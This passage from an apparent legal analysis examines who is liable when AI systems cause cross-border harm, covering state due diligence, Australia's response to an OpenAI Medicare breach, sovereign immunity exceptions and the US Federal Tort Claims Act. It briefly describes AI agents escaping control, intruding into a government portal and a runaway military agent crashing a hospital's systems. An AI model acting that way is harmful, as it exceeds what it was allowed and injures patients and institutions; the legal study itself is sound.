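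A state with few inspectors can argue that it lacked the capacity to control a developer, since due diligence takes account of what each state is able to do. The United States can't easily make that argument. In October 2023 President Biden ordered that industry standards for AI be set and that developers of the most powerful models share safety-test results with the government. His successor revoked the order. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and the governor vetoed it. Because a federal state is responsible under international law for its constituent units, both episodes are evidence that the United States had the means to regulate.

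Australia would have to name the steps that a reasonable government would have taken. These could include licensing for the riskiest agents, compulsory testing and a rule that companies report escapes within days. The United States would answer that a court should compare its conduct with that of other governments. That would be awkward for Australia, which had no such rules itself in June. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone.

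A claim over the June intrusion would probably fail on the size of the harm and on the state's knowledge. The claim would be much stronger if the same intrusion hit a hospital instead of a statistics portal and happened after the summer of 2026.

### Whether a voluntary accord counts as care

In a later case, the United States could cite the White House accord on AI as a step it took. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These partly overlap with the rigorous testing and human oversight that Just Security had said governments and companies should ensure. The accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court.

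The accord arguably counts toward due diligence, because due diligence leaves the choice of means to the state. The 2001 articles refer to legislative, administrative "or other action", including monitoring, and genuine audits by an outside auditor would be a form of monitoring. If a company signed the accord, complied with it and still had an accident that nobody could have anticipated, the accord would help the United States show that it had taken care.

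The argument that the accord does not satisfy due diligence is stronger. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over river pollution, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and to be vigilant in enforcing them against private operators. A government cannot be vigilant in enforcing a promise that it has no power to enforce. In a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state could not meet its duties merely by making a contract with the mining company, even though a contract, unlike the accord, binds the company. Their reasoning rested partly on a treaty that expressly calls for laws and regulations, so it does not automatically apply to AI. Still, the accord on its own would give the United States little protection after a serious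 accident. It has no bearing on the Medicare breach, which happened three months earlier.

### Australia's turn to company liability

Australia has directed its response at the companies. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his government had its own agencies conduct a rapid review. On 10 November 2026 it published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but did not publish the findings. Under the plan described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

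Albanese has said that reporting will be mandatory, but the recommendation is only that the government "consider" it, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

The review also suggested a new offence of failure to prevent, which a company would commit if it developed an AI model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. This would avoid the difficulty of proving a company's state of mind under existing law. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), explained that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor must prove that the company had them, which is very hard when the agent did something nobody foresaw. The police have not opened an investigation into OpenAI, and say they received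 no formal report of a crime.

Under the new offence, a court would examine what the company did to prevent the harm, much as international law examines what its host state did. The advantage for Australia is that it writes the standard itself and its own judges apply it. The disadvantage is that the offence may not reach companies headquartered abroad, and Edison notes that much will depend on how the law deals with them. Any penalty would also go to the treasury, and nobody has yet proposed a fund for victims.

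The plan would have two side effects on claims between states. If OpenAI had to report an escape within days, Australia could immediately pass the report to the United States, which would then have the notice that the UN norm requires. Australia also wants AI companies to train their models on its soil, to gain "access and influence" over them. If it succeeded, it would become a host state and owe its neighbours the same duty that it might now wish to invoke against the United States.

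### The argument for a duty to regulate extreme risk

A claim like Australia's concerns a past accident. Some lawyers argue that states are already breaking the law, before any accident, by leaving the most extreme risks unregulated. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument, focusing on the possibility that AI could cause human extinction.

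Druzin and colleagues start from scientists' disagreement about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Few scientists would put the risk at zero, and in a 2022 survey over a third of the AI researchers who took part thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The precautionary principle holds that where harm could be grave and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. Druzin and colleagues argue that this has become a general principle of international law, which judges can apply alongside treaties and custom.

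They also argue from the right to life. Human rights treaties forbid states to kill people arbitrarily and oblige them to protect people from threats by others. Combined with the principle of precaution, that obligation covers threats of unknown probability, so a government that lets companies build potentially catastrophic systems without rules would breach it. They find that existing laws, including the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, do not meet the obligation, because neither of these directly addresses extinction.

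The claim about precaution is the step most open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate its exact scope, and lawyers also disagree about whether it is law at all. When the United States challenged a European ban on hormone-treated beef in the 1990s, it argued that precaution was an "approach" and not a rule of customary law. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to settle the question in 1998. The judges in the 2011 seabed opinion went further and saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice used precaution as a guide to how careful a state must be.

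These rulings support a more modest version of the argument, in which precaution is part of due diligence. The seabed judges took that view, holding that a state cannot ignore plausible signs of risk merely because the science is incomplete. A claimant who shows such signs would not need to prove the probability of disaster. But precaution would then only make an existing duty more demanding, and the claimant would have to find that duty in another source of law.

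Druzin and colleagues base the duty on the right to life, which raises the question of whose lives a state must protect. The main global treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, refers to individuals within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The UN committee that monitors it said in 2018 that states must also take measures against activities on their soil, including by companies, that foreseeably threaten lives abroad. The United States has long held that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory. Just Security says only that the duty "arguably" extends beyond borders.

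Regional courts disagree on whether a state's jurisdiction can extend to people abroad who are harmed by activities on its territory. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that it can when the harm is environmental. The European Court of Human Rights refused to go that far in 2024. Six young people from Portugal had sued their own country and 32 others over climate change, and the court found that the other 32 had no jurisdiction over them. The United States is not subject to either court.

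The territorial objection is less damaging to this argument than to most human rights claims. A system that could kill everyone threatens people in the United States too, so the government would owe them the duty, and foreigners would benefit if it complied. But both foreigners and Americans would have trouble enforcing the duty, because the United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN committee.

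The argument is also of limited use to anyone who wants compensation. Its natural remedy is an order to regulate, and no one would survive extinction to claim damages. It might help after a smaller disaster. If a state had ignored plausible warnings of mass deaths and an AI system then killed a thousand people abroad, the state's neglect would be good evidence of a breach, though the claimant would also have to show that regulation would have prevented the deaths.

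### Harm despite a careful state

A host state that took due care is not liable for harm that happens anyway, so victims can go uncompensated, as the 2011 seabed opinion shows. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company can mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, wanted to sponsor a company but feared liabilities it could not afford. At Nauru's suggestion, the authority that regulates seabed mining asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what a sponsoring state owes.

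The Chamber answered that a sponsor must do its utmost to make the company comply, but need not guarantee that it will. More dangerous activities require more care, and the standard can rise as knowledge improves. The Chamber refused to set a generally lower standard for developing countries, because companies would then move to lenient "sponsoring States of convenience". AI companies could seek out lenient states in the same way.

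A sponsoring state has to pay only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage. If a company with only $10 million causes $100 million of damage, and its sponsor had proper laws and enforced them, the victims bear at least $90 million of the loss themselves.

The judges saw this gap and did not think they could close it by interpreting the treaty. They suggested that the seabed authority might set up a trust fund for damage that neither the company nor the sponsoring state had to pay for. The International Law Commission's non-binding 2006 principles, which cover hazardous activities in general, similarly recommend holding operators liable without proof of fault, backed by insurance or industry funds.

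Victims of an AI company are worse off than victims of a seabed miner. A miner cannot start work until a state sponsors it and accepts treaty duties, but an AI company needs no international sponsor. AI also has no equivalent of the seabed authority that could set up a fund to compensate victims.

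## Suing a foreign state in a national court

The hospital that lost its network to a foreign military's AI agent would probably sue first in its own country, where its lawyers know the courts and its witnesses live nearby. It would not have to persuade its government to take up the case. But national courts presume that they cannot try a foreign state, so the hospital's claim must fall under one of a few exceptions, most of which lawmakers wrote before computers could do much harm across a border.

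### From absolute to restrictive immunity

Nineteenth-century courts generally treated foreign states as immune whatever they had done. This caused little trouble while governments mostly ran armies and embassies. In the twentieth century governments also owned ships, sold oil and ordered cement, and a supplier they had not paid could find that no court would hear its case. Courts responded by limiting immunity to sovereign acts, such as policing or waging war, and excluding commercial acts that any private trader could perform. This approach is called restrictive immunity, and the US State Department adopted it in 1952.

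American diplomats still had great influence over individual cases for two more decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act's Requirements for Personal Jurisdiction over Foreign States* (2025), the executive branch would often file "suggestions of immunity", which courts generally treated as controlling. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA) gave the decision to judges, along with a list of exceptions to apply. The UK followed with its State Immunity Act of 1978, and Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa passed similar laws. China kept absolute immunity until its Foreign State Immunity Law took effect on 1 January 2024. Under that law's reciprocity rule, if another country gives China less immunity than Chinese law offers, China can reduce that country's immunity to match.

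No worldwide treaty on state immunity is in force. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention in 2004, but it needs 30 ratifications to take effect and has 24, according to *Stubbornness of the Territorial Tort Exception as Tech Develops*, a student post from the Fordham International Law Journal. The UK has signed but not ratified it. Judges still consult the text as evidence of what states accept.

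Under the national statutes, a foreign state is immune unless a listed exception applies. A British judge must respect the immunity even when the state does not take part in the case. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court held in *CC/Devas v. Antrix* that a claimant whose case fits an exception and who delivers the court papers properly does not also have to show that the defendant has other ties to the United States. The dispute was over a contract with a space company that the Indian government owns. The Court left open whether the US Constitution gives foreign states some further protection.

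These statutes give immunity to states and their agencies, but not to private contractors. When WhatsApp sued NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, in a US court, NSO claimed immunity because its customers were governments. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2021. In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay about $168 million, which the judge later cut to about $4 million. Someone harmed by a government contractor's AI agent may therefore do better to sue the contractor than the state, if the contractor can pay.

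### Waiver

A state can give up its immunity in a contract, in a treaty, or by arguing the merits of a case without objecting to the court's jurisdiction. If the hospital had bought a diagnostic system from a foreign health ministry, it could have insisted on a clause in which the ministry accepted the jurisdiction of the hospital's local courts. Most victims of an AI accident will have no contract with the state that caused it, so they would need a waiver in a treaty.

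States can waive their immunity by treaty. The law firm Womble Bond Dickinson describes a 2026 ruling in which the UK Supreme Court held that states do so when they join the ICSID Convention, a treaty on disputes between governments and foreign investors. The waiver covers English proceedings to recognise and enforce investment awards. A treaty on AI liability could contain a similar waiver, but governments have not written one.

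Courts are reluctant to infer a waiver that a state never expressed. Hugo Princz, an American who survived Nazi concentration camps, argued that Germany had implicitly waived immunity by breaking the most basic rules of international law. A US appeals court rejected the argument in 1994. Courts are also unlikely to treat a government's signature on a declaration about responsible AI as a waiver.

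### Commercial activity

The commercial activity exception covers contracts for goods and services, loans, and other business that a state carries on as a private party might. Under the FSIA, judges look at the nature of the activity and disregard its purpose, so buying boots for an army is commercial. The activity can take place abroad if it has "a direct effect in the United States".

An AI claim fits the commercial activity exception if the harm comes from a sale or a service. Suppose a foreign ministry sells a medical chatbot to American clinics, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Selling software is ordinary business, and the patients' injuries are a direct effect in the United States. It would not matter that the ministry built the chatbot to raise money for its public health service.

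The exception does not apply if the harmful act is itself governmental, even when a business deal led up to it. Scott Nelson, an American engineer, worked at a Saudi government hospital and said that the police had arrested and beaten him after he reported safety hazards. The US Supreme Court held in 1993 that his lawsuit concerned police power, not his employment contract, so Saudi Arabia was immune. Hacking claims can fail for the same reason. Elliott Broidy, an American businessman, accused Qatar of having his emails stolen and leaked. An appeals court dismissed his case against Qatar in 2020, describing the use of secret agents to gather foreign intelligence as "peculiarly sovereign conduct". The hospital's claim over a military AI agent would almost certainly fail here too.

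**Missouri v. China.** The largest recent award against a state under this exception arose from the COVID-19 pandemic. Missouri sued China, the Chinese Communist Party and several Chinese agencies in 2020. A federal judge, Stephen Limbaugh, dismissed the whole case on grounds of immunity. In January 2024 a divided appeals court upheld the dismissal of most of the claims but revived the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment early in the pandemic. The court held that this could count as commercial activity, since a private dealer can also buy up masks and keep them off the market.

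China called the lawsuit "absurd" and did not take part in a brief trial in January 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Missouri Threatens to Seize Chinese Assets Across US in $24 Billion Lawsuit* (2025). On 7 March Limbaugh entered a default judgment, a ruling against a party that has not defended itself. Missouri's expert had estimated that the state lost, or would lose, more than $8 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051. Antitrust law allows a court to triple such damages, which brought the total to more than $24 billion.

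Missouri's attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, promised to seize Chinese-owned farmland if China did not pay. The state then waited until 19 November 2025 to ask the State Department to deliver the judgment to China through diplomatic channels. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) notes that the waiting period before any seizure starts only once the judgment has been sent. Missouri asked for delivery to only six of the nine defendants, perhaps because it had served the other three by email, though that service may not have been valid.

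The Salina Post (2025) reported that by December the attorney general's office was drawing up a list of Chinese properties, and that legal scholars called the obstacles likely insurmountable. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, everything the defendants own in the United States is almost certainly immune from seizure.

Mississippi won a similar default judgment on 14 November 2025, for more than $25 billion. About $4 billion of that was actual damages, and most of the rest was a penalty of $1,000 for each of roughly 20.8 million masks, gloves and other items. Transnational Litigation Blog argues that the FSIA forbids such penalties against a foreign state. Nobody appeared for China to raise this objection, so the award is weak evidence of what a contested claim would be worth.

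Missouri's theory could help someone who accuses a foreign government of hoarding AI chips, but it doesn't help people injured by an AI system unless the state was selling the system or a service built on it.

### Injury on the forum's territory in US law

Most immunity statutes also have an exception for injury or damage in the forum state, the country whose court hears the case. It began with traffic accidents involving embassy cars and similar insurable risks. The FSIA version applies to "personal injury or death, or damage to or loss of property" in the United States that a foreign state or its officials wrongfully caused. The hospital seems to fit if it is American, because its network and patients are in the United States and the statute doesn't specify where the official has to be.

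US courts have limited the exception to wrongs that take place entirely in the United States, including the act that led to the harm. Lawyers call this the entire tort rule. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award damages.

*Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017) applied the rule to spyware. An American citizen in Maryland, using the name Kidane, opened an infected email attachment, and a program called FinSpy began recording his internet calls and his family's computer use. He sued Ethiopia, alleging that it was responsible. The appeals court in Washington held that Ethiopia was immune, even though the infection took hold in Maryland, because the forming of the intent to spy, the programming and the sending of the email all took place outside the United States.

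The court in *Democratic National Committee v. Russian Federation* (2019) followed the same rule. The Democratic Party's governing body had sued Russia over the theft and publication of its emails during the 2016 election. Judge John Koeltl called Russia the primary wrongdoer on the facts alleged but dismissed the claim against it. He wrote that the remedy for hostile acts by foreign governments was action by the US government, such as sanctions, and that the United States generally could not be sued in foreign courts either.

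An AI agent gives a claimant a new argument, though probably not a winning one. FinSpy did what its operators told it to do, but an agent may choose how to pursue its goal after launch. If it made the harmful choice on servers in Virginia, the hospital could argue that the choice was made in the United States. But the people who built the agent, set its goal and released it would still have acted abroad, which was enough to defeat the claim in Kidane. The hospital's claim has a real chance only if the state's people were also in the United States, for example if consular staff launched the agent from their office in New York.

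Even then, the FSIA excludes claims over a "discretionary function", a choice that leaves officials room for policy judgment. The court that dismissed Broidy's case treated Qatar's alleged decision to hire hackers as such a choice, although hacking is a crime in the United States. But a federal court held in 1980 that no state has discretion to order an assassination. It awarded more than $5 million over the 1976 car bombing in Washington in which agents of Chile's secret police killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister.

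The consular staff's decision to use an AI agent would probably count as policy. Breaking a binding rule, such as their own ministry's order to test the agent offline first, probably would not, because such a rule leaves them no room for judgment. The hospital would therefore need to identify both the rule and the people who broke it.

The exclusion defeats claims against a host state, because a foreign government's decision not to license or inspect an AI developer is a policy choice, and the government made it on its own territory. The FSIA also excludes claims for libel and misrepresentation, so if a foreign ministry's chatbot falsely accused an American of bribery, the American could not use this exception to sue.

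### The English spyware cases

English courts have reached the opposite result on remote hacking. The exception in section 5 of the State Immunity Act covers death, personal injury, and damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled on whether this exception covers spyware that a foreign government operates from abroad.

Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed are Bahraini dissidents who live in the UK. They say that from about September 2011 Bahrain's agents infected their computers with FinSpy, copied their files and spied on them through the cameras and microphones. They also say they suffered psychiatric injury when they found out in 2014. Bahrain claimed immunity because its agents were probably never in the UK, but it lost by three votes to two.

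In *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)*, the majority (Lloyd-Jones, Hamblen and Simler, 2026) held that section 5 requires an act in the UK that helped to cause the injury, and that other causes can lie abroad. Installing the spyware, running it and switching on the microphones were all acts on computers in England, and the agents did not need to be in England themselves. The judges attributed the American rule partly to the wording of the FSIA, which refers to "the tortious act", whereas section 5 refers to "an act".

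The judges' reasoning is useful to victims of AI systems. They held that an act can be done by "automated or remote means". They gave the example of a foreign state sabotaging the National Health Service's computers, and said it was not difficult to imagine serious injuries from the remote manipulation of a hospital's systems. If the hospital in the running example were in Manchester, its patients could rely on that passage almost as written. The state might reply that somebody in the judges' examples meant to reach the target, whereas nobody meant its AI agent to enter the hospital's systems. But section 5 refers to acts and omissions without requiring intention, so this looks like an argument about the merits and not about immunity.

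Lord Leggatt dissented, reasoning that a person acts where that person is. If someone in Scotland fires a rifle across the River Tweed and hits a person in England, the injury happens in England, but in his view the act of shooting takes place in Scotland. He also argued that international custom requires immunity for sovereign acts by people outside the forum state, so the majority's reading puts the UK in breach.

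The majority answered that a state infringes British sovereignty just as much when it sets off an explosion in the UK by drone as when it sends agents to do it. They saw a reasonable basis in state practice for an exception covering sovereign acts. The injury exception in China's 2024 law, for example, does not distinguish sovereign from private acts, although China criticised the UN draft for the same feature in 1990. Lord Leggatt has the stronger argument on precedent, though. The majority conceded that counsel had shown them no decided case in which a court took jurisdiction while the state's agent was outside the country. The drafters of the UN convention had also deliberately kept a requirement that the person responsible be present in the country, to exclude cross-border harm.

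The UK's exception has three limits that matter for AI:

- The harm must be death, personal injury or damage to tangible property. A payment network that freezes for a week causes economic loss, which is not enough without one of these. Exposure of private data is not enough either, so an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would probably fail.
- Section 5 does not apply to acts of foreign armed forces while they are in the UK. The older common law covers those and protects sovereign acts. Oddly, the hospital might be better off if the soldiers who released the agent stayed at home.
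- Immunity is only the first stage. The Supreme Court assumed that the dissidents' allegations were true, and the High Court still has to decide whether Bahrain ran the spyware and whether it caused their illness.

The first limit might be less strict than it looks. In a related case, *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the High Court judge Saini (2026) held that altering the data on a phone interferes with the phone itself, because the data is a physical feature of the device. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's disks, the hospital could argue that the agent had damaged tangible property. Saini was not ruling on section 5, so whether that argument would succeed under it is still open.

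Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist with asylum in the UK, said that Saudi Arabia had put Pegasus spyware on two of his iPhones in 2018 and arranged for men to attack him in London. Saudi Arabia lost its claim to immunity in 2022. The Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal after it failed to provide security for costs, and Saudi Arabia then stopped taking part. It also left two costs orders totalling £330,000 unpaid. In January 2026 Mr Justice Saini gave judgment for Al-Masarir without a trial. The award was £3,025,662.83, according to his solicitors, Leigh Day (2026). Of this, £100,000 was for psychiatric injury and £500 for the assault. Most of the rest was for lost earnings, because Al-Masarir had become too ill to make the YouTube videos he lived on.

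NSO has repeatedly said it sells Pegasus only to state bodies, which helped Al-Masarir. Once experts had found Pegasus on the phones, the question was which state had put it there, and the threats he had received from Saudi officials suggested it was Saudi Arabia. A claimant who finds traces of a commercial AI model cannot infer from them that a state was responsible, because anyone can subscribe to one.

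Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026), in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*, describe Al-Masarir's case as the first successful judgment on the merits against a foreign state for using spyware on a civil society figure in the UK. They list pending claims against Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, and warn that nobody knows how such a claim would go if the state defended it. The Bahraini dissidents filed their case in 2020 and spent six years litigating immunity alone.

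### Terrorism

The FSIA has two exceptions for terrorism. One applies to states that the US government has designated as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea. It covers a short list of acts that includes torture, deliberate killings outside the law and material support for them. The claimant or victim must be a US citizen or have certain links to the US government. If a designated state gave an armed group AI-guided drones and the group used them to kill an American, the family could sue that state, wherever the killing took place. The exception would not cover deaths caused by an AI agent that accidentally crashed a hospital's systems, because the killing has to be deliberate.

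Congress created the other exception in 2016 with the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA), mainly so that families of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 could sue Saudi Arabia. It applies to any state, whether or not the US government has designated it as a sponsor of terrorism. The claimant must show physical injury in the United States from an act of international terrorism there, and a wrongful act by the foreign state that helped to cause the injury. The state's own act can take place anywhere, so the "entire tort" rule does not apply.

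This makes JASTA the best American route for some attacks from abroad, but the conditions are strict. International terrorism means violent or dangerous crimes that appear intended to intimidate a population or influence a government. Acts of war don't count, and neither do omissions or mere negligence by the state. The hospital would need evidence that a foreign government knowingly helped someone attack its systems to terrorise people, and that patients were physically hurt. A claim over a runaway military agent fails because that intent is missing. A claim against a host state that neglected to supervise an AI company fails because the state's fault was an omission.

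Even a claim that fits an exception to immunity takes a long time. In August 2025, almost nine years after Congress passed JASTA, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the families' case against Saudi Arabia, but he had not decided whether Saudi Arabia was liable.

### Immunity for the gravest wrongs

Victims have argued that some wrongs are so serious that courts should be able to hear their claims even when no exception to immunity applies. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument by twelve votes to three in its 2012 judgment on Germany's wartime crimes in Italy. Italy had made two main arguments for letting its courts hear the victims' claims, and had also complained that Germany had not paid them enough.

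Italy first argued that Germany had committed many of the crimes on Italian soil. The Court held that customary international law still requires immunity for what a state's armed forces do on another state's territory during an armed conflict. It deliberately left open whether states are immune for other sovereign acts that cause injury abroad, which allowed the UK Supreme Court to rule as it did in 2026.

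Italy also argued that the crimes broke rules from which no state may depart, such as the ban on murdering civilians, and that such rules override immunity. The Court saw no conflict between these rules and immunity, which it treated as purely procedural. It also reasoned that if immunity depended on how serious the wrong was, a judge would have to hear the case to find out whether the court could hear it. If an allegation of atrocity were enough, claimants could defeat immunity by the way they drafted their complaints.

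In 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that Germany was immune from Italian lawsuits over Nazi war crimes. Italy's Constitutional Court refused in 2014 to apply the ruling, because it would leave victims with no court to hear their claims. Italian courts went on hearing claims, and Germany brought a new case at the ICJ in 2022.

Under the judgment, a state that releases an AI agent against an enemy's power grid during an armed conflict would have a strong claim to immunity in the courts of a neutral country if the agent spread to a hospital there. The Court has not decided whether the state would be immune if its soldiers did the same thing in peacetime. A British court would have particular difficulty with the wartime case, because custom appears to require an exception for soldiers who act from abroad and section 5 contains none.

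### The case for immunity

In the German case, the Court based immunity on the equality of states. That justification is less persuasive when the harm occurs in the forum state, because that state also has authority over its own territory. The majority in *Shehabi* relied on an earlier British ruling that territorial sovereignty is the core principle and immunity the exception to it. On that view, a government that hacks into a foreign hospital has itself failed to treat another state as an equal.

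Fear of retaliation is a more practical reason to preserve immunity. President Obama vetoed JASTA in 2016, warning that other countries would remove American immunity in return, and Congress overrode him. The response to Missouri's judgment against China is some evidence that the fear is justified. In December, Fortune (2025) reported on a Chinese lawsuit seeking the equivalent of $50.5 billion, about twice what Missouri had won. Missouri's attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, called the lawsuit a stalling tactic. The reciprocity rule in China's immunity law gives Chinese courts a formal basis for similar responses against the United States itself.

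The governments most active in cyberspace should worry about retaliation. The United States has a programme that pays private companies to break into foreign criminals' computers, and a company could easily damage the wrong machine in London. If someone in the UK were injured as a result, the United States would have no immunity under the *Shehabi* ruling.

### Proposals for a cyber exception

Reformers have proposed changing the statutes, the UN convention or the way judges read them. Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Homeland and Cyber Threat Act in 2019 and 2021. It would have let Americans sue a foreign state that broke into a computer in the United States, sent it damaging code or published what it had stolen. It would have applied wherever the state acted, which would have reversed the result in Kidane's case. Congress passed neither version.

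The student post in the Fordham International Law Journal suggests amending the UN convention, but acknowledges that this could take decades and would not bind every state. It also suggests that courts rethink what it means for the person responsible for a cyberattack to be present in a country. The UK Supreme Court has moved partly in that direction. American judges would find it harder because many precedents support the entire tort rule, so an American claimant probably needs Congress to act.

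Retaliation is the most serious of the three recurring objections to a cyber exception. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the exception to physical injury and major damage, which would keep ordinary espionage out of court. It could also let judges pause a case while the US government negotiates with the foreign state, as JASTA does.

The difficulty of proving who was behind an attack is a weaker objection, since judges already weigh incomplete evidence and can dismiss poorly supported claims. However, foreign states often don't appear in court. Saini insisted that a court need not accept everything a claimant asserts, even if the other side is absent, but the Mississippi award suggests that not every judge is as strict.

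One objection is that the exception would produce judgments nobody can collect. That is a reasonable concern for large claims like Missouri's, but it matters less to victims such as Al-Masarir, who also obtained a public finding, based on evidence, that a government had hacked him.

Lawmakers writing a cyber exception for AI would have to decide whether to require proof that officials intended the intrusion. The 2019 and 2021 bills were aimed at deliberate hackers, so the question did not arise. If lawmakers required that proof, the hospital would lose its case against the military whose agent strayed. Without the requirement, every government that runs AI agents on the open internet, including the one that passed the law, would risk lawsuits in foreign courts over accidents.

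## Suing a government in its own courts

Domestic sovereign immunity stops people from suing their own government unless it consents. This immunity is a matter of national law, and the legislature can lift it, whereas international law requires courts to respect the immunity of foreign states. A state's own citizens depend heavily on what the legislature decides, because international law rarely helps them. The Space Liability Convention, for example, excludes damage to the launching state's own nationals. If a US federal agency's AI agent shuts down a hospital in Ohio, the hospital can recover from the government only as far as Congress allows.

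### The Federal Tort Claims Act

Until 1946, an American injured by a careless federal employee had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill, a law awarding money to one person. The Congress of 1939 and 1940 considered more than 1,700 of these bills and passed more than 300, according to *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023). The bills took up members' time, and critics said the system favored people with political connections. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 moved most such claims to the federal courts.

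The claimant must show that a federal employee, acting within the scope of the job, negligently or wrongfully caused injury, death or loss of property. The government is then liable if a private person would be liable under the law of the place where the act occurred. A judge decides without a jury, cannot award punitive damages, and cannot make the employee pay personally.

Claimants who win get paid, and Congress has set up a permanent fund for this purpose. Contino and Kuersten put payments under the Act at about $525 million in the 2022 fiscal year. One appeals court upheld an award of more than $100 million over FBI misconduct that put several innocent men in prison.

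An AI system is not an employee, so the Ohio hospital cannot win just by proving that the agent behaved badly. It has to show that a federal employee was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent, and independent contractors do not count as employees. The hospital also needs a state law that would make a private company liable in the same situation, and state courts have decided little about AI. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability for cases in which a model goes badly wrong. If state courts adopted that idea as part of negligence law, it would also help people suing the government.

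### The exception for policy choices

The Act's largest exception is for a "discretionary function", and Congress later copied it into the FSIA. Judges first ask whether the employee had any choice, and then whether the choice was of a kind that policy considerations could influence. If both answers are yes, the government is immune, even if the employee chose badly.

*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) shows how a claimant can win at the first step. A child caught polio from a vaccine, and the family said that federal officials had licensed the manufacturer without first receiving safety data that the law required. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because officials had no discretion to issue the license without the data.

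*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made the second step harder for claimants. Federal regulators had taken part in the daily management of a failing Texas savings bank, and its former chairman blamed them for his losses. The Court held that even day-to-day management can involve policy. It also told judges to presume that when a rule gives an employee a choice, the employee's decision rests on policy. The employee need not have thought about policy, as long as someone in that position could have.

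The exception does not cover ordinary carelessness. One appeals court said the exception would not protect an inspector who took a smoking break instead of checking a machine. Another allowed a claim over toxic mould on food at a naval base's shop, because letting food rot does not involve weighing public policy.

There is little law on officials who rely on a faulty machine. In 2017 an FBI team in Atlanta raided the wrong family's home, and the lead agent blamed his satellite navigation device. The case, *Martin v. United States*, reached the Supreme Court in 2025. The issues included the exception for policy choices and a separate defence for acts that carry out federal policy (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Court rejected the separate defence and sent the case back for the appeals court to reconsider the exception. An AI claim would raise a similar question about whether an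 official who trusts a device without checking the address is making a policy choice.

### Strict liability, harm abroad and the armed forces

The Act covers only "negligent or wrongful" conduct, and in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) the Supreme Court read those words as excluding strict liability. North Carolina residents claimed that sonic booms from military aircraft had damaged their property. They could not show negligence, and the Court refused to let them rely on the rule that anyone who carries on an unusually dangerous activity must pay for the damage it causes. A claimant therefore cannot recover just by persuading a judge that a powerful AI system is as dangerous as explosives. *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability* proposes a limited form of strict liability for AI weapons, but Congress would have to amend the Act before anyone could sue the United States on that basis.

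The Act also excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country". This exclusion applies when the victim was injured abroad, even if the careless decision was made in the United States. Contino and Kuersten describe a family who said Air Force officials in California had wrongly approved their move to a base in Spain with poor medical facilities. Their daughter was born prematurely and suffered a birth injury, and the court dismissed the claim because she was injured in Spain. A Manchester hospital hit by an American military agent would lose in the United States for the same reason. Its injured patients would have a better chance in an English court, now that the UK Supreme Court has allowed claims over remote hacking. A separate statute lets the US armed forces settle some claims by people living abroad, but only if the military is willing to pay.

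The Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes claims that arise from combat "during time of war". A court applied this exclusion to the 1991 Gulf War, although Congress had never formally declared war. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing the government over any injury "incident to service". One claimant said that an army surgeon had left a towel in his abdomen. The Court reasoned that lawsuits would disrupt military discipline and that service members already had a compensation scheme. The same rule would apply to a soldier injured in training by a faulty AI targeting system.

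### Three claims over government AI

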